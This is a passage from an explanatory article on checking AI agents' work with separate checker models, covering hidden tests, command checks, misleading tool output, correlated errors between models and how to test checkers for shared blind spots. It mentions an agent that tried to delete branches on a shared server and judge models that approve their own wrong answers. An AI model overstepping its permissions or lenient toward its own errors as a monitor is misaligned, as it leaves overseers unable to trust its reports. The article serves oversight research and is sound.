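| Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | 16.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1, new conversation | 12.6% | 37.1% |

After four rounds of the bare message, Claude Opus 5.5 had repaired 28.8% of its failures in new conversations, compared with 44.5% after one round in which it was told which tests had failed. It learned only the tests' names, not their contents, so this feedback is consistent with withholding tests from the agent. A checker for the catering firm should likewise write "the notice clause contradicts row 140" instead of "row 140 is wrong".

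The 59% is probably better than an ordinary checker would achieve, because the messages in that experiment always agreed with the hidden tests. Cuadron and Gupta also tried a checker that sometimes rejected work that had passed. Working in one long conversation, GPT-6 Astra completed 49 of 100 chains without a checker and 64 with an accurate one. It still completed 64 when the checker rejected one correct submission in ten, but only 53 when the checker rejected half of them. Fewer than 2% of false alarms in the long conversation led the agent to break working code, compared with roughly 4–11% when the repair took place in a new conversation. False alarms may therefore do more harm when the agent can't remember the reasons for its earlier choices.

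BOBA-Bench covers only Python projects, many of them small, and uses specifications written by language models, so the exact percentages may not apply to other work. But the comparison between reviewers and outside tests shows that a developer should look for evidence the agent doesn't control before looking for a better reviewer.

### Five kinds of evidence

A developer can rank evidence by how little it depends on the checker's own judgement:

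| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program has a stated property for every input the proof covers | Whether that property is what the user needs |
| Hidden tests | The work gives the expected result in the cases tried | All other cases, and errors in the tests |
| Check before a command runs | The command is well formed and the program it calls exists | Whether running the command is a good idea |
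| Original document | What the source says | Whether the checker reads it correctly and whether a later document changes it |
| A model's opinion | The work looks right or wrong to that model | Any fact the model doesn't have |

A formal proof is a series of logical steps that a computer can check. It is the strongest evidence, but it applies only to a precise statement. For example, somebody could prove that a program correctly subtracts notice periods from renewal dates for every possible date. If the agent then gave the program an incorrect notice period of 30 days, the deadline would still be wrong.

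Hidden tests cover fewer cases but take much less work to produce. They are most useful when their expected results come from someone who knows what the work is for. In BOBA-Bench, the expected results came from tests that the projects' developers had written for their own code.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested an ordinary program, with no language model, that checks commands before they run. It checked whether each command followed the rules of the command language, whether the program it named was installed, and whether that program's help pages listed the options used. It caught 95.8% of 7,944 invalid commands and rejected 10.0% of 1,986 valid ones, typically taking under three milliseconds per command.

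With the first two questions, the checker caught half of the errors and raised no false alarms. The experiment's design determined that share, since half of the planted errors were of those two kinds. All the false alarms came from options that a program accepted but the checker had failed to find in the program's help pages. When the checker declined to judge one ambiguous kind of option, its false-alarm rate fell to 7.0% without it missing any additional errors.

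In everyday use most commands are valid, so most warnings about options would be false alarms. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only when it fails one of the first two checks, and showing only a warning when an option is doubtful. A command can pass all three checks and still be harmful. For example, the agent that tried to delete branches on a shared server probably wrote a valid command.

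Althoubi's second experiment looked at how an agent specifies where to change a file. When the file had shifted by one line, edits such as "replace lines 40–52" went wrong without any error message in 99.1% of trials. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never did so, as long as the software refused to act when it found no match or more than one. The catering firm could ask for quotations for the same reason. If the agent has to copy out the notice clause, a simple program can search the contract for those words and catch an invented quotation. If the agent only cites "clause 14", someone has to read the clause to find out whether the reference is right.

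Original documents rank below these checks because someone has to interpret them, but they are no less useful. The office manager can't learn what her supplier agreed to from a formal proof or a check of a command. A model's opinion comes last, but it may reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. A developer can use it to decide where to look, then get better evidence before accepting or rejecting the proposal.

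### When the evidence is misleading

A checker can consult a source and still be misled, because it sees only what its tools output. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes an AI research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The assistant's date search returned at most 20 documents, so its output for the year 1920 began "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 matches.

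Another tool reported that it had "Searched the FULL text" of a document after reading only the first million characters. In one search that Jeffries reproduced, the term first appeared 72 characters past that limit, so the assistant would have told the user that the document didn't mention it. In a real incident, the assistant gave a document's number as the number of a page scan. Almost every document number was also a valid scan number for another item, so the reference looked correct but led to the wrong one.

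To test whether clearer output would help, Jeffries had three models answer questions from two versions of the same search results. One version left out the limits of the results, and the other stated them, as in "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". With the limits stated, the share of answers that claimed too much fell from 100% to 8% in cases about incomplete searches, from 62% to 0% for incomplete lists, and from 100% to 20% for estimated page numbers.

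The same three models, acting as verifiers, depended just as much on the wording. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers about these three kinds of problem and showed each one to all three verifiers. They accepted the false answers all 90 times with the original output and rejected them all 90 times with the clearer output.

The clearer text contained the fact that contradicted the answer, so the verifiers only had to notice it and had not necessarily become better judges. Jeffries then left the tool output unchanged for 46 false answers that the agents had actually written. Some verifiers also received the missing facts, and some had to say whether the answer was correct instead of whether the output supported it.

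| Question for the verifier | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The facts were fully effective only when combined with the new question, which had no effect on its own. A checker asked whether the tool output supports an answer may reasonably ignore everything else it knows. A developer who gives a checker another source should therefore also instruct it to judge whether the proposal is true, not just whether it agrees with the agent's notes.

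Agents confused document and scan numbers in 100% of answers, and still did so in 94% when the output marked each number as a document number. Jeffries recommends that the software reject a number of the wrong type, so that the model doesn't have to notice the label.

All the cases came from one system and from faults that Jeffries already knew about, so the percentages don't show how common such faults are. The agents also had to answer from a single tool output, while a deployed agent could search again. Some of the clearer texts included instructions, such as not to call a term absent, which may account for part of the improvement. But other systems have such faults too. Jeffries used a short prompt to ask two coding agents to compare what each tool does with what it prints. They found twelve more problems in the archive's software, and the same prompt turned up others in two popular open-source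 agent systems.

A developer can use the same method before trusting a checker. The developer should confirm that each tool's output shows how much the tool searched, whether it cut the results short, which values are estimates and what each identifier refers to. This check is particularly important if the agent and the checker share a tool, because a fault in it would mislead both.

### Opening the packaging contract

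The catering firm's checker has to open the signed contract to find the 90-day clause. The checker can't rely on the agent's summary or the text the agent extracted, because a faulty scan may have turned "90" into "30". If the contract is a scan, the checker should look at the page image or convert it to text again with different software, then compare the results.

The checker should also search for how much notice the firm must give to stop the renewal, rather than for "30 days". A supply contract may well mention 30 days somewhere else, for example as the time allowed for paying invoices, and the checker could find that clause and approve the row.

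The clause might also be outside the main document. Many suppliers put notice periods in separate standard terms, and a later amendment can change them. The checker therefore needs access to the whole supplier folder and any emails in which the two sides agreed to a change. Its search tool should report how many files the folder contains and how many it opened. If it opened only 4 of 6 files, the checker should report the row as partly verified.

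Once the checker has the clause, an ordinary program can calculate the deadline. The checker can then report that the row gives 30 days and a deadline of 1 December, while the contract requires 90 days, which makes the deadline 2 October. It should include the sentence from the contract and a link to the page. The office manager can confirm that in a few seconds, which she couldn't do if the checker reported only that another model disagreed with the agent.

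The checker can't tell from the contracts folder alone whether the agent left out a supplier. To find out, the checker needs a list that the agent didn't make, such as the firm's record of payments. If the firm pays a supplier every month but the table has no row for it, the checker should ask why.

### Proposals that no test can settle

Even when the checker can read every document, some proposals depend on judgement. The office manager can learn from the contract when she may leave her packaging supplier, but not whether a cheaper one will be as reliable in December.

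*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals of this kind. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model had to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and almost all the models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 both scored near chance, although they were then among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

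The comparison somewhat favors the researchers, because the test includes only pairs on which experts had a clear view. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Their estimated agreement was 53% before the discussion. It rose to 68% after the discussion, counting only preferences held with strong confidence, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

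Both the researchers and the model had little information to judge from. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model couldn't search the web. A model with more time and sources might do better. It's also unclear how often the researchers were right, since the test records what they preferred, not how the research turned out.

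A checker that agrees with experts 60% of the time shouldn't be able to approve or reject such proposals by itself. But even a proposal that depends on judgement usually contains some checkable facts. For a research proposal, a checker can find out whether the data exist, whether somebody has already done the experiment and whether the budget adds up. A person can then decide whether the project is worth doing. For important decisions, it is sensible to copy the procedure in TASTE, in which two people score the options separately before discussing them.

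The office manager might get a recommendation to replace her packaging supplier with a cheaper one. The checker can verify both prices, the notice period and the number of late deliveries in the past year. It should mark the new supplier's reliability as "could not verify" instead of guessing. She could then get some evidence of that reliability by ordering a week's supply of boxes from the new firm before giving notice to the old one, as long as she does so before 2 October.

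## Estimating how many errors both models will miss

The office manager can test a new box supplier with a trial order, but for most of the table she depends on the checker being right where the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent gets 10% of notice periods wrong, and the checker would get 5% wrong if it read the same contracts itself. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 10% × 5% = 0.5% of contracts, or one in 200. Engineers once used the same multiplication to argue for duplicating critical software, but an experiment in the 1980s showed that the result can be far off.

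### Programs written separately that failed together

In multi-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs all the versions and takes the majority result. This result should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

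Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Contact between students doesn't explain the shared faults, since some appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification either, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment.

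Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and the two answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the versions together might be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that extra versions were useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced most errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

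A majority vote still helped a great deal. A single program failed 387 tests on average, and a group of three failed 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

The benefit was smaller in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

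### Why separate systems fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if nobody copies anybody. For each case *x*, let *θ(x)* be the share of all programmers who would get that case wrong. We can call this the difficulty of the case. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is *θ(x)*². Averaged over all cases, this gives:

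chance that both fail = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the usual multiplication. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between cases, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 contracts are clear, and the other 100 are difficult because the notice period is hard to find in separate terms. Each of two models misreads 5% of the clear contracts and 55% of the difficult ones, so it gets 45 clear and 55 difficult contracts wrong, or 10% overall. The two models will both misread about 32 of the same contracts, 2 clear and 30 difficult. That is more than three times the 10 contracts you would expect from multiplying 10% by 10%.

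Two systems can both have low error rates without being independent, because most of their errors may fall on the same difficult cases.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. If different cases are hard for an agent and its checker, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance. This covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both, but it can also be close to zero or negative. A useful checker therefore needs to do well on the cases that are hard for the agent.

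Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for systems that almost never fail. But an agent that gets one contract in ten wrong makes enough errors for a developer to measure the overlap.

### A formula for two systems

A developer with one agent and one checker can't easily estimate the difficulty of every case, but can measure how often the two err together. The error correlation, *r*, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and higher if they coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate the chance that both err, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates:

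joint error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The joint error rate can't be higher than the smaller of the two error rates, because two systems can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes.

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the two square roots are 0.3 and about 0.218, so the formula becomes 0.005 + 0.065*r*. For 1,000 tasks, on which the agent makes 100 errors, it gives these results:

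| Error correlation | Tasks both get wrong | Share of the agent's errors that the checker also makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.26 | 22 | 22% |
| 0.36 | 29 | 29% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 50% |

A checker that is wrong on 5% of all tasks can therefore be wrong on 29% of the tasks the agent gets wrong. Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 on pairs of language models.

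Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation could fully describe shared failures, because the chance of a shared failure varies from case to case. A correlation measured on clean contracts may be too low for a folder of poor scans.

### What counts as an error

Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same claims and counted accepting a false claim as an error. But an agent and its checker do different jobs, so a developer has to define "error" carefully before using the formula.

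The formula applies if the checker works out the notice period in every contract before it sees the agent's answer. An error by either one is then a wrong notice period, and both error rates are measured over all contracts. The formula also applies to two checks on the same bad proposals, such as the self-check and the separate checker. An error then means letting a bad proposal through, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates.

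A formula with a correlation term doesn't work if the developer combines the agent's error rate on all contracts with the checker's miss rate on bad proposals. That miss rate already includes any shared blind spots because it is measured on the agent's own errors, so the correlation term would count them twice. In the first section, 10% of the agent's proposals were bad and the checker missed 25% of those, so 10% × 25% = 2.5% of all proposals, or 5 out of 200, were bad and got through. False alarms don't belong in the formula either, because a checker can't raise one on a bad proposal.

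Two models can also both be wrong but give different answers. If the agent writes 30 days and the checker reads 60, the office manager knows to open the contract because the figures differ, even though neither is right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures joint failure and error agreement separately. Joint failure is how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and error agreement is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Comparing answers misses only the errors on which the two models agree.

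### Errors that get past the self-check

If a self-check has already removed some of the agent's errors, those that reach the separate checker aren't a representative sample. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors, 60 easy to spot and 40 hard. The self-check catches 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, while the separate checker catches 90% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
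|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent makes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Self-check catches | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Errors that reach the checker | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Checker catches | 10.8 | 9 | 19.8 |
| Both miss | 1.2 | 27 | 28.2 |

If the checker saw all 100 errors, it would catch 54 easy and 10 hard ones, a catch rate of 64%. But it catches only 19.8 of the 48 that reach it, or about 41%. A developer who measured the 64% separately and applied it to those 48 errors would expect about 17 to get through, but about 28 do.

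The two checks don't influence each other in this example, so within each group the checker is as likely to catch an error that the self-check missed as any other. Yet with overall miss rates of 48% and 36%, the formula gives 28.2 joint misses only if the correlation is about 0.46. Differences in difficulty are enough to create this correlation, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

Improving the self-check on easy errors would hardly help. If it caught all 60 of them, the number of errors that get past both checks would fall only from 28 to 27. With the self-check unchanged, if the checker caught half of the hard errors instead of a quarter, the number would fall to about 19.

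Engineers face a similar problem when they debug several versions of a program. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. In the example here, the self-check leaves mostly hard errors, which the checker is also likely to miss.

### How similar the errors of language models are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers on two public collections of multiple-choice questions. Among the 71 models tested on the first, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among the 349 models tested on the second, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

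Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. But the errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even after the researchers adjusted for company and design.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. They calculated how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict, taking into account which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are. They compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models were more similar by this measure. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that the trend arises simply because stronger models get only the hardest questions wrong.

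Both studies also suggest that a checker tends to approve errors it would make itself. In Kim and colleagues' study, models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever it matched their own. In Goel and colleagues' study, judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was right more often, at 51% against 41% for the small Qwen model.

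The models in these studies are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in one comparison, including GPT-5.5, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, though with so few problems the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Adding more models from that group would not catch those errors.

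Models may also agree on wrong answers more often in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If an agent and checker are both wrong in 29 cases, as in the table above, they would give the same wrong answer in about 17 at the 60% rate and about 25 at the 87% rate. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong options, so these rates may be too high for open questions. But two models could still easily give the same wrong answer to an open question, for example by independently guessing that a notice period is 30 days because that length is common.

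### What changing the model family does

If models from the same family make similar errors, a checker from another family should share fewer errors with the agent. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true.

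With one type of probe, the error correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 within families to 0.35 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

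The formula shows why a lower correlation reduced joint acceptance so little. With the first type of probe, in families with more than one model, joint acceptance due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims. Joint acceptance due to the models' individual error rates, which correlation does not affect, rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. The worked example above shows a larger relative drop, from 29 shared errors to 22, because it assumes much lower error rates and keeps them fixed.

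The choice of pair mattered far more than the choice of model family, with joint acceptance ranging from 0.5% to 29% between pairs. However, the models judged ready-made claims rather than each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks another's output.

### Nine judges and a judge of another type

A developer might hope to solve the problem with a whole panel of checkers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To find how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used this formula, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average error correlation between pairs:

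effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. The result cannot exceed 1 ÷ *φ*, or about 2.6, however many judges there are.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the main set of questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Many of the questions were chosen because people disagree on them, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings.

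Kohli then measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. On the main set, this measure explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer scale. This suggests that the office manager can't reliably find the contracts both models will misread by looking for those she finds hard. It doesn't refute Eckhardt and Lee, because they measure difficulty by how many of the systems fail, whatever the reason.

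A different type of judge doesn't necessarily make different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On 84 of the most confident errors by a decision model called Jev, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

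Some of those errors may be matters of opinion. Among items that several people had rated, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The second decision model learned partly from labels written by an OpenAI model, which could explain some of its similarity to the language models.

Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system in which Jev decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. With the cheaper language models, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they chose the best confidence threshold in hindsight. The system often saved money, because Jev cost far less to run, but it couldn't correct errors that Jev made confidently.

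### A lower bound without an answer key

To measure joint error directly, a developer needs to know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without those answers, that two models share at least some errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask each model about each claim separately. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on their joint error.

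Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim. The developer can count these 6 contradictions without an answer key, so the lower bound is 6%, while the actual joint error is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. Because a shared flip involves no contradiction, the developer can't distinguish it from two models agreeing on the truth.

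The developer can't detect a shared flip from the verdicts alone, because if both models accept claim A and reject claim B, their verdicts would be the same whichever claim was true. Without knowing the correct answers, the only upper bound the developer can get is the rate at which both models accept the same claim. The rate of shared flips would be that high only if the models were wrong every time they agreed, which is unlikely.

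The share of the joint error that the bound reveals depends on the models. Many models tend to answer "yes" to almost anything, which produces contradictions. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for this, the bound accounted for 30–78% of the joint error in the models' answers, depending on the data. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2–11% was false. A model trained to answer consistently would produce hardly any contradictions, so its bound would be close to zero even if it shared many errors with the other model.

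The catering firm could ask both models whether the packaging contract requires at least 60 days' notice, and separately whether less than 60 days is enough. If both models think the period is 30 days, they will reject the first statement and accept the second. Their answers will be consistent but wrong, so the contract will add nothing to the lower bound. A high bound is therefore a clear warning, but the models may still share many errors when the bound is low. The two statements also have to be exact opposites. If the contract ends without renewing, both could be false, and accepting them would no longer prove what the method assumes.

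### Whether accuracy matters more than diversity

Since changing the model family does so little, a developer might just choose the most accurate checker available. The formula partly supports this. An agent with a 10% error rate and a checker with a 5% error rate share 29 errors in 1,000 tasks when the correlation is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the shared errors to 22. Halving the checker's error rate to 2.5%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces them to 19.

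More accurate models also tend to make more similar errors, so the correlation may rise above 0.36. Halving the checker's error rate would still help, because a checker that makes 25 errors can share at most 25, which is fewer than 29. A smaller gain in accuracy may not help. If the checker's error rate fell only to 4% and the correlation rose to 0.42, the two models would still share about 29 errors.

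Several experiments favour accuracy. In the test on Colombian law, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Kohli's best judge matched the panel on one set of questions and clearly beat it on two others. The comparisons of same-model and cross-model review in an earlier section also suggested that a reviewer's ability often matters more than who made it.

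But a developer can pick the best judge only after testing the candidates against known answers. The nine judges in Kohli's main test averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel, at 72.0%, did better than a judge chosen at random would on average.

A panel can also beat its best member despite correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon checked product descriptions with 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each. The average error correlation was 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Yet it agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. Panels of three judges agreed with the labels 91.8% of the time when they used three model families, and 89.9% when they used one family with three prompts.

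The 95.0% is somewhat inflated, because Amazon usually accepted a label without human review when the panel agreed with it. An expert who examined 400 of those cases overturned 3%. Amazon's task may also have suited a panel better than Kohli's. A judge could often read the product text to settle whether a laptop stand was silver, whereas people disagreed about many of Kohli's questions. Checking a notice period against the contract is closer to Amazon's task.

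Accuracy and diversity both matter because they affect the share of the agent's remaining errors that the checker catches. In the example with easy and hard errors, the checker caught 64% of all errors but only 41% of those that got past the self-check. Suppose a second checker catches 70% of the easy errors and 45% of the hard ones. It would look worse in a general test because it would catch 60% of all errors, but it would catch 51% of those that got past the self-check. The catering firm should choose the second checker if it doesn't reject many more good rows.

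## Testing a checker for blind spots it shares with the agent

The 41% and 51% in that comparison are made up. To get real figures, the developer has to run each candidate checker on proposals with known faults. The results depend heavily on which faults the proposals contain, so most of the work goes into preparing the test.

### Preparing the cases

The developer first writes down what counts as harmful and what as misleading. For the catering firm, a harmful row might be one that would make it miss a deadline or lose a service it needs, and a misleading row might be one that the contract contradicts. The developer also needs rules for borderline cases, such as whether a row is misleading if it says prices are fixed when the contract describes them as "expected to remain stable".

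*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) illustrates how long it can take to settle such rules. Its author labelled samples of answers by hand and compared the labels with an AI judge's verdicts. In the first sample, both disagreements were over answers that included an extra claim, a case the rules hadn't covered. The second sample produced twelve disagreements, of which five were the author's own mistakes, three were clear misses by the judge and four were borderline. After another revision, two judges still agreed with the author on only 20 and 22 of 30 items. Both the author and the judges could easily tell whether a response had answered the question, but had difficulty telling whether it had slightly overstated the answer. The developer should expect to revise the definitions after a trial round, and should finish revising them before comparing checkers.

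Next, the developer collects real errors that the agent made and its self-check missed. Errors that the self-check caught don't belong in the test because they never reach the checker. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that testing on errors from any other source measures the wrong thing, since a checker can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones its agent tends to make. The developer also can't predict a checker's blind spots from the errors it makes when it does the task itself. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning and structural errors in its own proofs but overlooked many such errors when it checked proofs.

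Each error then needs a correct proposal for the same task, ideally from another run in which the same agent read the contract correctly. Without such pairs, a checker could score well by rejecting every row that came from a long or badly scanned contract. The checker should review the two versions in separate sessions, because seeing them together could reveal that one must be wrong.

Some harms are too rare to turn up in a sample, such as a recommendation to cancel the firm's only refrigerated carrier. The developer can add seeded faults to cover these. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to take a good answer and damage it in a controlled way. The damaged answer can then be labeled as worse without anyone reviewing it, but that label is right only if the change really makes the answer worse. Changing "90 days" to "30 days" makes it worse, but changing it to "three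 months" may not. The developer should drop any seeded fault that the agent's self-check catches, and report results on seeded faults separately from those on real errors.

The checker also shouldn't know who wrote a proposal. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, lists several ways to reduce a judge's bias, including hiding which model wrote each answer, randomising the order of answers and controlling their length.

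Finally, the developer counts misses and false alarms separately. A rejection should count as a catch only if the checker names the actual fault. If it rejects the packaging row for a spelling mistake, it hasn't found the wrong notice period. Song used a similar rule, crediting a reviewer's finding only if its location and keywords matched a planted error. Many papers treat acceptance as the "positive" result, so their false-positive rate is the miss rate and their false-negative rate is the false-alarm rate.

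### Having every checker judge every agent's errors

A checker can have a high miss rate without sharing the agent's blind spots. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) notes that the checker may approve almost anything, or that a strong agent's errors may be so subtle that any checker would miss many of them.

To tell these explanations apart, the developer needs at least two models. Each does the task as an agent, and each then judges both sets of errors as a checker. Suppose this gives the following miss rates, where the same letter means the same model:

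| | Agent A's errors | Agent B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Checker A misses | 40% | 20% |
| Checker B misses | 22% | 38% |

Checker A misses 40% of agent A's errors, 18 percentage points more than checker B, which misses 22%. Checker B misses 38% of agent B's errors, 18 points more than checker A, which misses 20%. The average of the two differences, 18 points, is the excess miss rate that comes from a model checking its own errors.

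The difficulty of the errors can't explain this excess, because each subtraction compares two checkers on the same errors. General weakness can't explain it either. If checker A were worse than checker B overall, it would also miss more of agent B's errors, but it misses fewer. Even if checker A missed 10 percentage points more of each agent's errors, raising its miss rates to 50% and 30%, the two differences would be 28 and 8 points, and their average would still be 18.

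Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, did this with six models that answer questions about medical images. Every model judged all the wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written each one, making 122,364 judgements in total. After the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for how lenient each checker was and how hard each agent's errors were to spot, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. The corresponding figure in the invented table is about 2.4, though the two aren't strictly comparable because Jin and colleagues also adjusted for differences between individual questions.

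These were small open models, with roughly four to eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the large models behind most agents. But the design works for any set of models. With two models, the developer learns only the average excess, and needs a third to find out whether one model accounts for nearly all of it.

The table can still mislead if a model favours its own style of answer, right or wrong, because that would also raise its miss rate on its own errors. Jin and colleagues therefore had the models judge equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The models favoured their own correct answers, but they favoured their own wrong ones by 7 points more on average. This gap ranged from 26 points in one model to about zero or slightly negative in three others. The developer can make the same comparison with the correct proposals from the test. If each checker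 accepts its own correct proposals 6 points more often than the other checker does, then only about 12 of the 18 points are specific to errors.

To find out why a checker missed a particular error, the developer can hide the proposal and ask the checker to do the task itself. If it also reads the notice period as 30 days, the two models misread the clause in the same way. If it reads 90 days but still approves a row with 30, seeing the proposal probably influenced it. Jin and colleagues had models retry 1,503 questions they had got wrong, without showing them the first answer. Only 8% of the new answers were right, and 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

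If the catering firm's agent runs on model A, the first column of the table is enough to show that checker B is the better choice. The second column shows that the better checker depends on the agent, so the firm should switch to checker A if it later moves its agent to model B.

### Labels that contain the agent's error

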